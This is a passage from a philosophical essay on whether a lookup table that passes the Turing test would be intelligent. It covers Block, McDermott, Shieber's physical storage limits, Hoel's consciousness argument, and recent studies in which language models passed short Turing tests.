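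The rules for rewriting are mindless, but so is an operating system, and that doesn't make the programs it runs mindless. Applying the rules requires working out the model's reactions in advance, which amounts to executing the code for reacting. Under ground rule 3, the model has mental states when it executes that code, so the conversion puts the model through every possible conversation.

McDermott asks in a footnote whether it would be ethical to create a model of a person, run it for an hour-long test, reset it, run it a few more times and then discard it. His method of converting a program into a table would do something similar on a vastly larger scale.

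Others have considered a table made this way and concluded that the mind is outside it. In *PHIL/AI*, a message to an internet mailing list, Hal Finney (1997) imagined running all possible conversations through a conscious program and recording its replies. He remarked that his telephone, which was smaller than a shoebox, could already converse in English and easily pass the Turing test. Nobody thinks the telephone is intelligent, because the person talking is at the other end of the line. Finney thought the table was likewise a channel to the program that had produced it, except that the program had run in the past.

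Yudkowsky uses a cellphone to make much the same point in *GAZP vs. GLUT*. He adds that computing the table from a specification of a human brain would create "uncounted googols" of human beings (a googol is 10^100). Most of them would go mad, because their inputs would bear no relation to their outputs. He thinks the table would not be conscious if someone instead drew the right one by pure chance.

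Finney and Yudkowsky write about consciousness, which McDermott sets aside, but their account of where the mind is located applies equally well to intelligence. The thinking behind a joke happened when the model ran, and the table only repeats it.

Taken literally, ground rule 2 may disqualify McDermott's own table, if a running model counts as a sentient being. But his argument for the rule leads to a different result when models replace the actors. The original chain of cases began with an actor at the keyboard, which was cheating. With a model instead, the chain begins with a program taking the test live, which is allowed. If a delay makes no difference, then using many models to work one turn ahead is also allowed, and so is the finished table.

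McDermott could use this argument to keep his table in the contest, but it would not show that the table has a mind of its own, because it treats the table as a way of communicating with the model after a delay.

Block also has a doubt about the model. He imagines a robot whose head holds a computer containing a description of your psychological mechanisms. The computer takes a description of what you hear and deduces what you would say. He then replaces the computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a Chinese manual about your psychology. When someone asks for your favorite philosopher, the person, who understands neither the question nor the answer, deduces that you would make the noise "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it.

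If manipulating descriptions of thoughts is not thinking, the model of Aunt Bertha may not have been intelligent even before it was converted to a table. Block only sketches this argument, and McDermott's complaint about anthropomorphism is justified here, because the tiny person's ignorance of English does not show whether the whole system understands it. McDermott can also answer the argument with Block's own footnote on causal relations. The model has a state for each of Bertha's psychological states, and if those states affect one another as hers do, the model meets Block's condition, even if someone calls the states descriptions.

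### A complete list of dispositions

McDermott anticipates the objection that his conversion gradually replaces real thinking with mere dispositions to behave. If it does, the list has mental states only if behaviorism is true, and most philosophers consider behaviorism refuted.

Block explains one of the main reasons, an argument due to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. A behaviorist might define wanting an ice cream cone as being disposed to grasp one when someone offers it. But people who want a cone will grasp it only if they know what it is, don't suspect it is a tube of axle grease, and don't care more about avoiding an obligation to return the favor. The definition of one mental state therefore has to mention others.

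McDermott replies that this difficulty disappears when the test lasts an hour, because the list of dispositions that replaces each mental term is then finite.

This shows that the list could be completed, but not that having the dispositions on it is the same as having the mental state. A short test may even make mental states harder to tell apart. Suppose one turn remains, and one version of Bertha has forgotten her sister's birthday while another remembers it but has decided to pretend she doesn't. The two might give the same answer to every question the judge could still type, in which case all their remaining dispositions would be the same although only one of them has the memory.

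The reply also comes close to assuming its conclusion. Block offered the lookup program as a counterexample to behaviorism, so a reply that relies on a behaviorist analysis needs an independent reason to think behaviorism is true of short-lived machines.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. He concludes that the example actually supports some version of behaviorism, and cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. McDermott's table makes this position hard to defend if "linguistic behavior" means the replies typed during the hour, because those match the model's exactly. The defect would have to lie in some wider use of language that the test doesn't cover.

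### The same chain, used against consciousness

Several recent papers use lookup tables in arguments about consciousness, which usually assume that a table has none. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) gives the table minimal potential for consciousness because a single if-then step has nothing internal for most theories of consciousness to apply to. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) requires that the parts responsible for what a system would have done in other circumstances also contribute to what it actually does. A table seems to fail that condition, since its unused rows contribute nothing to its output.

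McDermott starts with a program that has mental states and argues that the equivalent table has them too. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, uses a similar chain of steps to argue in the opposite direction, from a table that he takes to lack consciousness to the conclusion that an equivalent language model lacks it as well. His intermediate step is a simple neural network with one hidden layer, which can approximate the language model's outputs as closely as desired.

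Hoel's argument is about which theories of consciousness an experiment could test. Experimenters infer consciousness from what a system says and does, so they would draw the same conclusion about the language model and the table. If a theory implies that only the language model is conscious, its prediction for the table conflicts with that inference, and Hoel considers the theory falsified. If it implies that both are conscious, it must rely on their outputs alone. No experiment could then contradict it, and he dismisses it as trivial. He concludes that current language models are not conscious under any acceptable theory. He thinks the argument doesn't apply to humans because they keep learning, while a deployed language model stays fixed.

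Hoel's own denial that the table is conscious weakens his argument. A theory that counts the language model as conscious but not the table fails his test because of its prediction about the table, which he believes is correct. Anyone who thinks internal processing matters will say that the table's outputs are misleading evidence of consciousness, as Block says they are of intelligence. McDermott's conversion also challenges the exemption for learners, because it turns a program that learns the judge's name into a table that never changes but behaves the same way over a fixed hour.

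A program can have an equivalent lookup table without working by lookup itself. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that, in the cases it discusses, the evidence makes it highly implausible that language models work by lookup.

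## What a passed Turing test can show

The claim that passing the Turing test shows intelligence can be conceptual or evidential. The conceptual claim is that the ability to pass guarantees intelligence, because having that ability is all there is to being intelligent. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber compares this to fluency in Italian. A man who chats in perfect Italian for an hour can't be faking fluency the way a boy can fake a cold by coughing. The weaker, evidential claim is that in the world as it is, a machine that passes is almost certainly intelligent. Similarly, footprints on a beach are excellent evidence that someone walked there, even though the wind could conceivably have shaped the sand that way.

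Block argues against the conceptual claim. His lookup program only has to be possible, because a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition.

Block also considers whether the link between sensible conversation and intelligence might be a law of psychology instead of a definition. He answers that the table would presumably break only laws of physics, such as limits on how densely matter can store information. Human psychology might be the same even if gravity followed an inverse cube law. Similarly, a world with room for the table could also contain people with minds like ours, and the supposed law of psychology would be false there.

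None of this weakens the claim that passing the test is evidence of thinking. In a 2009 guide to the test, which McDermott quotes, Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argue that Turing never claimed more than that. They seem to accept that the table would be unintelligent. But they argue that it is too big to exist or to be searched, and that Turing's claim that a machine which does well in his game thinks needed to be true only in the actual world.

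McDermott agrees that Turing was not defining "think," but adds, "I don't see what difference the possible worlds make." They make little difference to his own question, which is whether the table would have a mind if it existed, but they matter a great deal to the value of the test. McDermott complains that Block's argument has led many people to conclude that passing is no evidence of intelligence at all. Copeland and Proudfoot can rebut that conclusion without showing that the table has a mind, because if the table can't exist, it can't be what passed the test.

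### How long a table could last

Their reply depends on the table really being impossible, and for a short enough test it isn't. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber calculates the longest test that a lookup program could be ready for. His formula is

t = log2(S) / β

where t is the length of the test in seconds, S is the number of bits the machine can store, and β is the number of bits of information in a second of conversation. A test of t seconds allows about 2^(βt) different conversations, and the machine needs at least one bit for each.

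English is predictable enough that a word carries only about five bits of information. At 200 spoken words a minute, β is about 16.7 bits per second. For S, Shieber supposes that the machine fills a sphere 13.8 billion light-years wide, the distance light travels in the age of the universe, and stores one bit in every cube one Planck length across. That gives about 5 × 10^183 bits and limits the test to 36.6 seconds. By the same formula, an hour-long test would need about 10^18,000 bits.

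A machine of that size could not fetch its replies in time, because nothing travels faster than light. If a signal has to get from the edge of the storage to the judge during the test, a 36.6-second test allows a radius of at most 36.6 light-seconds. The smaller machine can handle only a shorter test, which reduces the radius again, and the calculation settles at 27.1 seconds. As Shieber points out, this also means that the result no longer depends on the age of the universe. He tries several other assumptions:

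| Storage | Longest test |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, ignoring the time to fetch a reply | 36.6 seconds |
| As much as a signal can cross during the test | 27.1 seconds |
| A sphere with a radius of one mile, at the same density | 23.1 seconds |
| A limit based on surface area, from work on quantum gravity | about 18 seconds |
| A one-mile radius, with a terabit per cubic centimeter | 5.6 seconds |

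In a blog post titled *…“blockhead” argument…*, Shieber says that a memorizing machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds" and that he assumes only the laws of physics. Only the last row is that short, and it relies on a realistic storage density, which is not a law of physics. The speaking rate is not a law of physics either. Judges in a Turing test type rather than speak, and at 40 words a minute the 27-second limit becomes a little over two minutes.

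The calculation also mistakenly puts 1.6 × 10^35 Planck lengths in a meter, when the correct number is about 6.2 × 10^34. But storage enters the formula only through its logarithm, so correcting the error shortens the first limit by a quarter of a second. For the same reason, no plausible change to the physics would bring the limit close to an hour.

### From one conversation to all of them

A table too small to hold every possible conversation might still contain the one that takes place, and so pass the test. Even random typing could pass once by luck. Shieber's 2007 paper uses the interactive proof, an idea from computer science, to infer a general ability from a few passed tests. In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a prover until the chance of being fooled is negligible.

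Suppose the prover claims that two large networks are connected in different ways. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles the labels on its points and asks which network it was. If the two differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the prover can only guess, and has a 1 in 2^k chance of guessing right k times in a row. A prover making a false claim therefore has about one chance in a million of giving twenty correct answers in a row.

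Shieber treats the Turing test as a similar procedure, though by analogy and not as a formal proof. Suppose we say that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. If we choose k sequences at random, the probability that a machine without this capacity would respond sensibly to at least three-quarters of them is less than e^(-k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

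A machine with the capacity to pass the test must be able to handle a huge number of conversations that nobody ever tries. A lookup table would need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the test, which physical limits rule out. Passing repeated tests of even a minute or so would therefore show, with a tiny chance of error, that the machine is not a lookup program. In this paper Shieber uses a rougher limit of 140 words of conversation. Even if he had underestimated the universe's storage by a thousand orders of magnitude, the limit would be only about 800 words.

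The weak point is the random choice, because human judges don't pick their remarks evenly from everything they could say. They ask about the weather and people's jobs, and a machine could do well on such questions and badly on the rest. Shieber recognizes a version of this problem in the "cooked demo," where the questioner sticks to topics that the program handles well. The transcript looks impressive, but only someone who knows how the questions were chosen can treat it as evidence.

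Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection. He grants that the lookup program is conceivable, so passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. He also relies on the premise, which he does not try to prove, that a machine with a general capacity for conversation and no exponentially large store is intelligent.

### Requiring a small program

David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed in the late 1990s that a machine should have to pass the test and also compress its information about the world. As McDermott describes it, this amounts to requiring a program of reasonable size, which excludes a lookup table.

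The philosopher Daniel Dennett had put a similar idea to Block in 1978. Dennett suggested defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that Dennett was conceding his main point, because this definition makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the machine.

He added that the condition is ambiguous. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, some cut-down version of the table might qualify. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since our minds may only postpone it.

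Block is right that adding the extra condition means giving up the purely behavioral form of the conceptual claim, but someone who makes only the evidential claim can add it without conceding anything. If Shieber is right, nobody has to open the machine to check its size, because a long enough series of tests would reveal it.

### Machines without a table

A limit on size does not exclude all the machines in Block's paper. He also imagines a computer that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body. It calculates how the light from the screen would affect those particles, and therefore which keys your fingers would press. A second computer simulates your neurons, and a third uses a theory of your psychology. The particle simulator continues the conversation by solving the same equations again, so if it can run for an hour, it may be able to run for a decade.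 Block thinks that when it types what you would type about philosophy, it is calculating trajectories and not doing philosophy.

These machines matter for McDermott's claim that the table argument is the only argument against the sufficiency of the test, apart from arguments that cognitive science is impossible. In his conclusion, he describes this exception differently, as any argument that would count against every program connected to a judge by a keyboard. His examples are Searle's Chinese Room and Stevan Harnad's argument that symbols need some connection to the world to have meaning.

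The second description is more accurate. Searle could accept that computer models explain thinking and still deny that the models themselves think, just as a model of a storm can be correct without getting anything wet. Cognitive science could continue under that view.

The psychology simulator falls under the exception, because it is essentially McDermott's model of Aunt Bertha, and if it doesn't think, his model doesn't either. It is less clear whether the particle simulator does. Someone could believe that a program organized like a mind would think but that one that only simulates physics would not. They could then argue that the test is insufficient without relying on a table or challenging cognitive science, so McDermott's "only" is too strong.

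The argument is not very good, however, because the simulated neurons would affect one another as real ones do, which seems to meet Block's own condition on causal relations. Block calls the machines only "arguably" unintelligent and admits that his case is incomplete. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that the claim went too far.

Block makes a more ordinary objection near the start of his paper, that judges are gullible. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private, and Block expects that a more complex program without intelligence could fool almost anyone. This objection doesn't depend on an impossible machine or on doubts about computation. McDermott answers that nobody has such a program and that a serious test would expose one. He dismissed the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, because the interviews usually lasted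 five minutes and the organizers asked the judges not to probe too sharply.

McDermott did not much like the Turing test even when it was done properly. He agreed with earlier critics that its influence on AI research had been mostly negative, and he thought it obvious that a program could be intelligent without passing. He found it hard to doubt that passing is sufficient for intelligence, but only because he thought a program would have to be a close model of human psychology to pass, which is more than Turing wanted to require.

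### Language models

McDermott wrote in 2013 that no program had come close to passing. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported that two programs had passed. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

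| Program | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to adopt a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21% |

The persona was an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not simply guessing. But the games had a median of eight messages, which made them as short as the Loebner interviews that McDermott complained about.

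Most interrogators also did little to expose the program. They made small talk in 61 percent of games. Those who said something strange, or told the program to ignore its instructions, were right most often. This is the problem with Shieber's random choice of remarks, since people seldom ask the unusual questions that are informative.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report a later, longer test in *Cultural Competence in Context*. In games of 30 to 100 minutes, 36 judges in Finland questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. The researchers expected ChatGPT to fail because its training data contain far less Finnish than English. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Colloquial Finnish misled many judges, who took it as a sign of a human author.

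The length is somewhat deceptive, because judges asked only about five questions each and were answering someone else's questions at the same time. McDermott imagined about fifty exchanges in an hour. There were also so few verdicts that the judges' true accuracy could be nearly two-thirds. Machines still do worse in speech, where human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) classified dialogues correctly 73 percent of the time.

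These programs are too small to be Block's table. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits at 16 bits each. By Shieber's formula, a complete table of that size would cover only about 43 bits of conversation, or nine words. The program can carry on far longer conversations, so it must compute most of its replies rather than look them up.

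A program that is small and works out its replies may still not be intelligent. ELIZA is tiny and works out its replies, but no one argues that it is intelligent. For Block, whether a program is intelligent depends on the kind of processing it does, and we can infer little about that from its size.

The scores don't settle the question either. GPT-4.5 did twice as well with a persona as without one, though a few paragraphs of instructions presumably did not make it more intelligent. A skeptic can conclude that the test rewards style, since the interrogators cited linguistic style more often than any other kind of reason. A defender can answer that GPT-4.5 already had the capacity and only needed to be told what sort of person to imitate. Segersven and Henttonen think that people who dismiss fluent conversation as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence it takes. But the two now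 use the test to find out whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, and no longer as a measure of intelligence.
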